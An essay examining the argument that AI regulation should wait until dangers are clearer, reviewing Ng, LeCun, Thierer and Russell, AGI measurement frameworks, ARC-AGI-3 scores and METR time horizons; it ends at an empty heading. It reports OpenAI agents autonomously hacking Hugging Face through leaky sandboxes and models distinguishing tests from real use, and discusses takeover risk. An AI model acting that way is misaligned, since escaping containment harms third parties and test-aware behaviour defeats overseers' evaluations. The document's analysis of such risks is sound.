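# Are current AI systems too narrow for their dangers to be known yet?

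## The argument for waiting, and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, detecting a disease or writing a program. For more than a decade, researchers and policy analysts have disagreed about whether governments should restrain its development to prevent catastrophes. Those who advise waiting argue that current AI systems are too narrow to show what the grave dangers will be. They say rules written now would be based on guesses, so developers should be free to innovate until the dangers are concrete enough to study.

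The defenders of this view rarely set it out in full. The best known are Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera; Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks; and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington. Each has supplied parts of it in interviews, posts and testimony. Put together, the parts make an argument with five premises:

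1. Present AI systems are narrow.
2. The grave dangers of AI need general agency.
3. Nobody can know what form those dangers will take until more general systems exist.
4. People will gain that knowledge while they can still correct course.
5. Restraint now costs more than it saves.

The conclusion is that governments should leave AI development alone until the grave dangers become clear.

### What the words mean

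*Narrow AI* is a system that performs well at one task or a few related ones and cannot transfer its ability to others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, cannot summarise a letter. *General-purpose AI* is a model or system that performs a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, as defined in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. ChatGPT, for example, drafts letters, finds errors in programs and explains chemistry.

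*General agency* is the ability to pursue goals over long periods in many kinds of environment, planning and correcting mistakes without help. A system with general agency could open a shop in an unfamiliar city when asked, replace a supplier that went bankrupt, and still be running the shop a year later. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches a capable adult across the range of cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. For example, it could learn bookkeeping this month and chemistry teaching the next, as well as a capable adult could. Under definitions based only on test results, a system could count as AGI and still lose track of a month-long project.

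Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into three kinds: malicious use, where a person uses AI for harm such as fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon; malfunctions, where the system fails or escapes human control; and systemic risks, which arise from wide adoption, such as damage to the labour market or to people's ability to decide for themselves. Of these dangers, only loss of control plainly needs general agency. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, for example, the criminal supplies the goal and the persistence.

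The claim that grave danger requires general agency therefore depends on which dangers someone has in mind. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, traced most doomsday scenarios to fears of a "God-like AI". That may well be true of the scenarios that drew attention in 2023, but it does not show whether other kinds of danger can also be grave.

### Why the conclusion needs all five

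The argument for waiting fails if any of its assumptions is false. If current systems are already general, the systems everybody was waiting for have arrived. If narrow systems can do grave harm, narrowness is no reason to wait. A program that only designed viruses would be as narrow as AlphaGo and still dangerous. If somebody can already describe the dangers, there is no missing knowledge to wait for. If the knowledge comes too late, waiting means accepting the harm. And if restraint requires little sacrifice compared with the harm it might prevent, it is worthwhile even against a danger that nobody can yet describe, much as people insure a house without knowing how it might burn.

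The premise that restraint costs more than it saves would be enough on its own to justify waiting, but assessing it involves the other four premises. What restraint saves depends on how likely the harm is, whether present systems could cause it, and whether a later correction would work just as well. Someone who thinks restraint is too expensive whatever the answers has a reason to wait, but that reason has nothing to do with how narrow AI is.

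A person can accept that present systems are narrow and still reject the conclusion by denying any one of the other premises. A person can also doubt the most extreme warnings without supporting waiting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), for example, dismissed the idea of human extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but held in the same piece that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

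### Ng: overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 a reporter asked Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about machines wiping out the human race. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports his answer, which people still repeat. Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

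In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a written answer from the same period at Baidu, Ng tied the comparison to the state of the technology. Ng wrote that AI was "still very limited" and that nearly all its economic value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Such examples are scarce. Ng argued that fear of killer AI was leading policy makers to spend resources on a phantom. But Ng also wrote that everybody in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". This counts against waiting, because a step to more general systems that nobody can predict might not leave time to prepare.

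By December 2023 the argument had changed and no longer depended on AI being narrow. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, presented to a US Senate forum, describes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. It argues that governments should therefore regulate applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and leave the underlying technology alone. An electric motor can drive a blender or power a laboratory that makes a bioweapon, and its horsepower is a poor guide to how it will be used.

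The statement also has the most explicit defence of the idea that warning will come in time. Ng argued that before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist group build a dangerous organism, it will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply, and that these cures would be the early warning. People could at least watch for that signal. But the argument depends on how long the interval between the cures and the weapons would be, which Ng did not say. Ng's examples also don't fit the idea that grave danger needs general agency. The statement lists three catastrophes that people fear, an AI takeover, AI-aided cyberattacks and AI-aided bioweapons, and humans would plan the last two.

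Ng made a rough calculation of the chance of the takeover over the next 100 years. It multiplies the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000); that the other leading systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100); and that it acquires the means to kill everybody (less than 1 in 100). The product is less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, which press reports of the figure tend to leave out, but also said the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small in any case. The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If each step is ten times more likely, the product is a thousand times higher, or 1 in 10,000. The steps may also be correlated, since a system capable enough to get past the others would probably be better at acquiring the means to kill everybody.

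Ng has since held to the same view. In a November 2025 letter in The Batch (2025), a newsletter from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, Ng described AI as "general, but not that general". Ng wrote that language models handle far more tasks than earlier AI did but are "still highly specialized" compared with people. Ng would not trust one by itself to prioritise a calendar or choose lunch, and thought AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, was decades away or longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 Ng called the warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation.

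Ng supports some government action. In the Senate statement, Ng asks for rules on risky applications, transparency from companies with many users, and money for government agencies to estimate catastrophic risks. But Ng wants to postpone restraints on the technology itself, perhaps for good.

### LeCun: no safe jet before the jet

LeCun argues that nobody can make a machine safe before somebody has designed it. The post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI with worry about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects safety to come through "iterative refinement", as it did with cars and aeroplanes, and says that mistakes along the way might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. In another version of the comparison, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reposts, he adds that nobody yet has the beginning of a design for a system smarter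 than a house cat. He applied the argument to policy in remarks that Gizmodo reported, saying that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anybody had invented them.

The comparison with jets supports the argument for waiting less than it seems to. Engineers needed a jet to make one reliable, but people could know without one that an aircraft full of passengers might crash. LeCun acknowledges this in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, when he says it takes no great skill to "imagine hundreds of scenarios of how a turbojet can blow up". The hard part is designing a reliable one. His point is therefore about when engineers can find the remedy, while the argument for waiting needs a claim about when people can recognise the danger. In the same interview, he even sketched a remedy ahead of the design, proposing that future systems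 have hard-wired objectives so that they cannot produce an output that breaks their guardrails.

Aviation is also a precedent for both sides. TIME's editors added a note to the interview that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's safe airliners. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts the odds of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 for somebody boarding a flight in the United States or Canada in 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union now. It credits regulation, starting with the 1958 law that created the Federal Aviation Administration. Better engines and instruments surely helped too, and the figures cannot separate their effect from that of regulation. Still, the iterative refinement that LeCun admires went on under a regulator for most of the jet age. It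 also relied on everybody who was not on board surviving each crash, and people who fear a loss of control over AI doubt that the harm would be limited in that way.

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he again described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a dead end. Forlini interviewed him that autumn for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), after OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He called them "totally preventable", saying that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have held them, were leaky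 and badly designed.

Perhaps they were. But these agents broke into another company's computers even though, by LeCun's own account, their technology will not lead to anything close to human intelligence. AI can therefore cause harm of that size without the design that LeCun says is still missing.

### Thierer: permission by default

Thierer offers a rule for governments called *permissionless innovation*, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms after they appear. He defines it in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) to mean that innovation should continue unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later".

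Thierer rests this on five assertions. Innovation is the most important determinant of long-term human well-being. People learn by trial and error. Constraints should be the last resort. Policy should follow evidence of concrete potential harm and disregard "worst-case hypotheticals". And where governments must step in, flexible responses after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls in advance. The first of these is a claim about cost and the last takes for granted that a later response can still work. None of them mentions how narrow AI is, and Thierer applies the same rule to drones and 3D printing. Narrowness comes in with Thierer, Castillo and Russell, in *Artificial intelligence and public policy*, who gave the "nascent stage" of AI as a reason for prudence about regulating it. (This is Raymond Russell, not the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who takes the opposite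 side.)

In a March 2025 interview, the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer accepted an exception to the rule: precaution has a stronger claim when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must meet all five conditions, the exception is hard to satisfy in time, because little may be left to do once an irreversible catastrophe is both highly probable and immediate. Thierer may instead mean that each feature adds weight to the case for precaution, in which case the exception could cover much of what worries the other side. His later statements show no sign that his default position has changed. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he urged Congress in September 2025 to keep European-style AI regulation out of the United States.

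Thierer's chief example of the harm done by precaution is nuclear power, which he says regulators have nearly eliminated. Stuart Russell uses the same industry to argue the reverse in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He blames the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for the industry's decline, and notes that the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. The two accounts are compatible, because accidents frighten the public, who then demand strict rules. If that is what happened, an industry that prevents its first disaster may also escape the heaviest regulation, and some early restraint would gain it at least as much as it lost.

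A more recent version of the case for regulatory restraint doesn't rely on AI being narrow. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that there is no "one" AI, only tools with uses in medicine, commerce, defence and so on, and that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with each. This resembles Ng's distinction between applications and technology. But criminal and civil liability mostly apply after an injury, so much of Lind's approach also depends on harms leaving somebody able to sue and something to repair.

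### The reply from Russell and Bengio

Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, answered the Mars comparison in 2019 without claiming that the AI of the day was general. He argued that when to start worrying depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. A danger 40 years away is already an emergency if it takes 50 years to prepare for. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was inaccurate, because companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He thought a closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

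LeCun rejects the asteroid comparison because engineers know what an asteroid is and can start designing something to deflect it, whereas nobody has a design for superintelligence to work on. Russell responds that one fault is already visible. AI systems are usually built to pursue a fixed objective, but people cannot write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine would pursue the incomplete objective anyway. The two mainly disagree about whether safety work can be useful before the finished design exists. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) said that his research had focused on the problem of control for the past decade, so he had acted on the belief that such work can be useful early.

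Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, emphasizes how fast AI is progressing. He opens *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), given to the same Senate forum as Ng's, by noting that in 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. Fast progress weakens the case for waiting even if present systems are narrow, because it leaves less time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself.

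### Two dilemmas about timing

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Eguiluz and colleagues). By the time the need is apparent, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This problem of when to control a technology is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. It arises because people find out what a technology does by using it widely, and meanwhile they build businesses, habits and infrastructure around it.

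This is a problem for simply waiting, because two of the premises are in tension. The more general and widespread AI has to become before its dangers are known, the more society will depend on it by then, and the harder it will be to correct. A defender of waiting can hold both premises only by also assuming that AI will stay easy to change, and neither Ng's comparison with electricity nor LeCun's with aviation suggests that it will.

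If nobody can foresee the need, an early rule may well hit the wrong target. Ng's complaint about horsepower concerned a 2023 White House order that used the amount of computation behind a model as a measure of its risk. A new administration has since revoked that order, so early measures do not always become permanent, though a president can cancel an executive order far more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

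Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policy makers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that a technology would become fixed in place, and Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can too. Waiting for evidence also assumes that tests will produce it, which is a special difficulty for AI because, they note, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

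Which mistake is worse depends on how bad the harm would be and how easily people could undo the rule, and neither dilemma settles that. Collingridge did not think the problem was insoluble, and Eguiluz and colleagues read him as favouring governance that adapts as evidence comes in. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed one version of this, requiring transparency first and using what it reveals to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accepts the reasoning, since laws are hard to undo, but objects to the timetable. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At the time, Amodei estimated that "powerful AI" was one or two years away.

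## How broad the abilities of present AI systems are

It was easy to check whether AI systems were narrow when the best-known ones were programs like AlphaGo. Present models handle many kinds of tasks but fail at some that look easy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case that puzzled the company. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. Researchers use the term *jagged capability* when a system performs well on some hard tasks but fails at others that people find easy.

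Whether a jagged system counts as narrow depends on how much weight one gives its gaps relative to its strengths, and researchers have proposed several ways to weigh them.

### Ten abilities at ten percent each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the breadth of AI systems' abilities. The paper's 33 authors include both Bengio and Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of statistics about how people's scores on different tests correlate. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory to some degree.

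The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. The tasks resemble those psychologists give to people. To test on-the-spot reasoning, for example, an examiner has the system sort cards by an unstated rule, which it must infer from being told whether each guess was right. To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask it to summarise the ending of a draft novel they showed it the day before. A system that passed everything would score 100 percent and count as AGI.

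| Ability (10 percent each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

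GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, gaining in seven of the ten abilities but not in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage fits Ng's doubts about letting a model prioritise a calendar or choose lunch. A system that retains nothing from one day to the next can't learn which meetings can move and what the boss won't eat, as a good human assistant does within a few weeks.

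Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one. Their main example is the context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once. Developers put a whole codebase or months of messages into it, so the model appears to remember them. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

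The totals are less precise than they look. People grade the systems by hand from descriptions of the tasks, so two graders can reach different figures, and the paper describes its equal weights as one choice among many. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The profile is more useful than the total because it shows where to look for gaps in the newer models.

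### What an average leaves out

A system could score a total of 57 by being mediocre at everything, or by being excellent at half the abilities and very poor at the rest. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that adding up the scores treats abilities as interchangeable, as if good hearing could make up for having no memory. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term storage, so Fourati argues that a general intelligence needs an adequate level of every essential ability.

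Fourati's remedy is to use stricter averages. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, which for ten scores is the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. All three belong to one family of averages. A low score pulls the geometric mean down further than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean further still.

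Suppose a system scores 90 on seven abilities and 10 on the other three. Its arithmetic mean is (7 × 90 + 3 × 10) ÷ 10 = 66. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 90⁷ × 10³, which is about 47. Its harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (7/90 + 3/10), or about 26. A system that scored 66 on all ten abilities would have a mean of 66 by every method, so the spread of the three means measures how uneven the first system is.

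Fourati calculated a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0 for GPT-5, using an earlier version of the scores in which its total was 58. A combined figure, which averages over the range of means from arithmetic to harmonic, was 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

These lower figures depend almost entirely on one ability. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the figure of 16 depends on the size of that number. If GPT-5 had scored just 1 percent on memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 39. If it had scored 30 percent, a case that Fourati simulates, the geometric mean would have been about 55, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by only three points. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, but the match was probably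 a coincidence. Four teams of contestants have since passed 85 percent on those puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and their scores are not proof of balanced abilities.

Fourati is right that a sum can make a system look more capable than it is, but the best average depends on the job. Running a shop for a year takes nearly every ability on the list, so one zero might ruin the business, and the harmonic mean would be the fairest summary. For work like checking a mathematical proof, which doesn't require musical ability, every average misleads, and it is better to look only at the abilities the work needs. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to conceding this when they recommend publishing the full profile with the total, since a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would still have a form of amnesia.

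### Comparing systems with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Google DeepMind, proposes doing without a total score. It too lists ten faculties, though not the same ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest.

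The procedure has three steps. First, a system attempts a wide range of tasks that its developers have not seen, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of adults, representative of the population but with at least an upper secondary education, does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, evaluators calculate the share of those people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

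This standard compares AI systems with real adults instead of an imagined well-educated one, which is a clear improvement. It is also harder to meet than it seems. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. But fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten, because someone who reasons better than most may have an ordinary memory or little social skill. People's abilities are uneven too, although they tend to rise and fall together more than those of AI systems do. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a more even profile than many of the people it works with.

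So far the framework is a plan, and the paper illustrates it with hypothetical systems instead of scoring real ones. The paper also finds large gaps in the existing tests of attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, which is the faculty that sceptics of present AI care about most.

### Games without instructions

One recent test does measure learning, at least over short periods. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small computer games that no player has seen before. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the test and co-founded the foundation, has long held that intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires new skills. The games therefore contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that stored knowledge helps little.

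A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what the moves do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

To score each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100, the AI gets (10/100)² = 1 percent for that level. If the AI needed 12, it gets 69 percent. A total of about 70 percent can mean that a system finished every level with roughly a fifth more moves than a good human, or that it was quick on some levels and failed others.

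The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So some people can finish each game, but the typical person would not finish them all.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The table shows how some leading models have scored since then on games the foundation keeps private.

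| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The last four rows draw on Faisal and on ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had given 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

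The two setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps between moves. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets long.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin discounts the near-perfect score for this reason, but the adapter contains no hints about the games and only stops the software from discarding the model's reasoning after each move. A person who forgot everything except a few notes would also play worse.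 The adapted score is therefore the better guide to what a finished product can do, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different developers. Even in the standard harness, the best score rose from half a percent to 81 percent in about eight months.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The model wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. ARC Prize does not claim that this amounts to AGI.

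The games wait for the player's next move, so they don't test quick reactions or control of a body. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude physical skill from their score, so a system could reach 100 percent without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's work on world models is aimed at a similar gap. A model that does well at puzzles may still give false answers instead of admitting uncertainty. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models still guessed when they lacked the facts, some far more often than others. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the model's perfect score and users' complaints about failures.

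### The case that the gains are narrow

The best argument against reading too much into scores of this kind comes from the paper that introduced the test, ARC-AGI-3. It argues that present models can automate work in a field if they have seen enough of the field in training and the field offers an exact way to check answers, as programming does. Human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. The paper also objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence", on the grounds that the peaks in ability are just where developers have trained the model.

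They also explain how a model can do well on a private test without having seen it. A developer asks a model to invent tasks like the public examples, has it solve them, keeps the solutions that a program can verify, trains it on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats this until the model has practised on millions of similar tasks. The model then has little left to work out on the real test. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. Those tests use numbers to stand for colours, and the foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

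A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying human insight. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on a different game. The harness designed by Zeng and colleagues has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13 percent to 95 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Sceptics can say that the engineers supplied the method, and the engineers can answer that the model must already have had the ability, since they didn't change the model.

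Sceptics also argue that models do not learn from experience. A model's numerical weights are fixed after training, so whatever it picks up while working is kept in its context window or in files, whereas a person would have acquired a skill.

Memorised answers can't explain the scores, because the private games differ from the public ones by design, and the foundation checked for novelty by testing whether one short program could solve two games at once. Practice on lookalike games might still explain part of them. Developers had about five months between the release of the test and GPT-6 Astra's result, and the scores alone can't rule this out. But if that is what happened, developers took less than half a year to bring within reach a kind of task at which every model had failed. A government that wants to know what AI will soon be able to do has little reason to care whether the breadth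 came from one general skill or from many rounds of training. The foundation itself expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

Some evidence also comes from problems whose answers could not have been in the training data. According to Faisal, the foundation pointed in December to AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Because proofs can be checked exactly, these results are consistent with the claim that models do best where answers are verifiable, but not with the stronger claim that models only recombine solutions they have already seen. The foundation now says the gap is in invention, which means creating new ideas rather than exhaustively working through problems that people have already formalised. It plans to test for this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

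*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns new games by keeping notes. Frieder built it on a freely available Chinese model and ran it for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder designed it for this contest, so the score is weak evidence of generality, but it shows that a model can learn the rules of a new game without changes to its weights. Games are short, however. Over a job that lasts months, the notes pile up and the model has to find the right one when it needs it, which is the difficulty Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

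Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a model has the same underlying abilities as a person, so they see notes in a file as a workaround for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can accomplish, and they would test it with its built-in tools attached. They admit that this has the awkward consequence of making a model seem more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Their approach is more useful for judging danger, because a system uses its tools to act in the world.

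Specific sceptical claims also go out of date quickly. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, treated a score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as a scandal for an otherwise impressive model. Within two months, the score was eight times as high.

### What "narrow" can still mean

The leading systems are no longer narrow in the original sense. GPT-5 scored above zero on nine of the ten human abilities, and its successors can learn games that nobody has explained to them.

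Current AI systems can still be called narrow in weaker senses of the word. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks, which is close to Ng's "general, but not that general". Someone who follows Fourati can call a system narrow if it lacks even one essential ability, and long-term learning is still the best candidate for a missing one. Someone who follows the ARC Prize Foundation can say that a model's skills extend only as far as its training.

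Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of several families of definitions, only one based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on human psychology or learning efficiency did not. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, however, and for learning efficiency it included a best contest score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the 2026 winner scored 91 percent. The result for psychological definitions has a firmer basis, since it rests on the systems' missing memory.

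The argument for waiting assumes that AI is narrow in the original sense, a collection of separate tools like AlphaGo. Studying such tools might reveal little about what a more general system could do. Studying a jagged system might reveal more, because it already has some of a general system's abilities, in places beyond the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI, including one that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks. They note that some such systems could arrive before AGI. A system's weaknesses prevent only the harms that require the abilities it lacks, and a poor memory for last week's conversations might be no obstacle to creating a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack.

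## How well present systems act on their own over long tasks

Many people who call present AI narrow mean that it lacks general agency, so nobody could give it a goal, leave for a month and expect to find the work done. A system can answer questions on nearly any subject and still be narrow in this sense if it does nothing until somebody asks the next one.

The best-known measure of how well AI systems act on their own over long tasks is the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act, for example by running a program and reading the result. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models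 for dangerous abilities.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The first version had 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which took 56 minutes, was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Among the longest was an eight-hour task to make a program for testing stock trades run much faster. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four has a length of two hours. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, researchers estimated the length.

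Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a computer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon.

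Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. Reaching that takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.31, halvings of task length. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 16 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

| Length of task for a human | Agent's chance of success |
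|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

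### What the number leaves out

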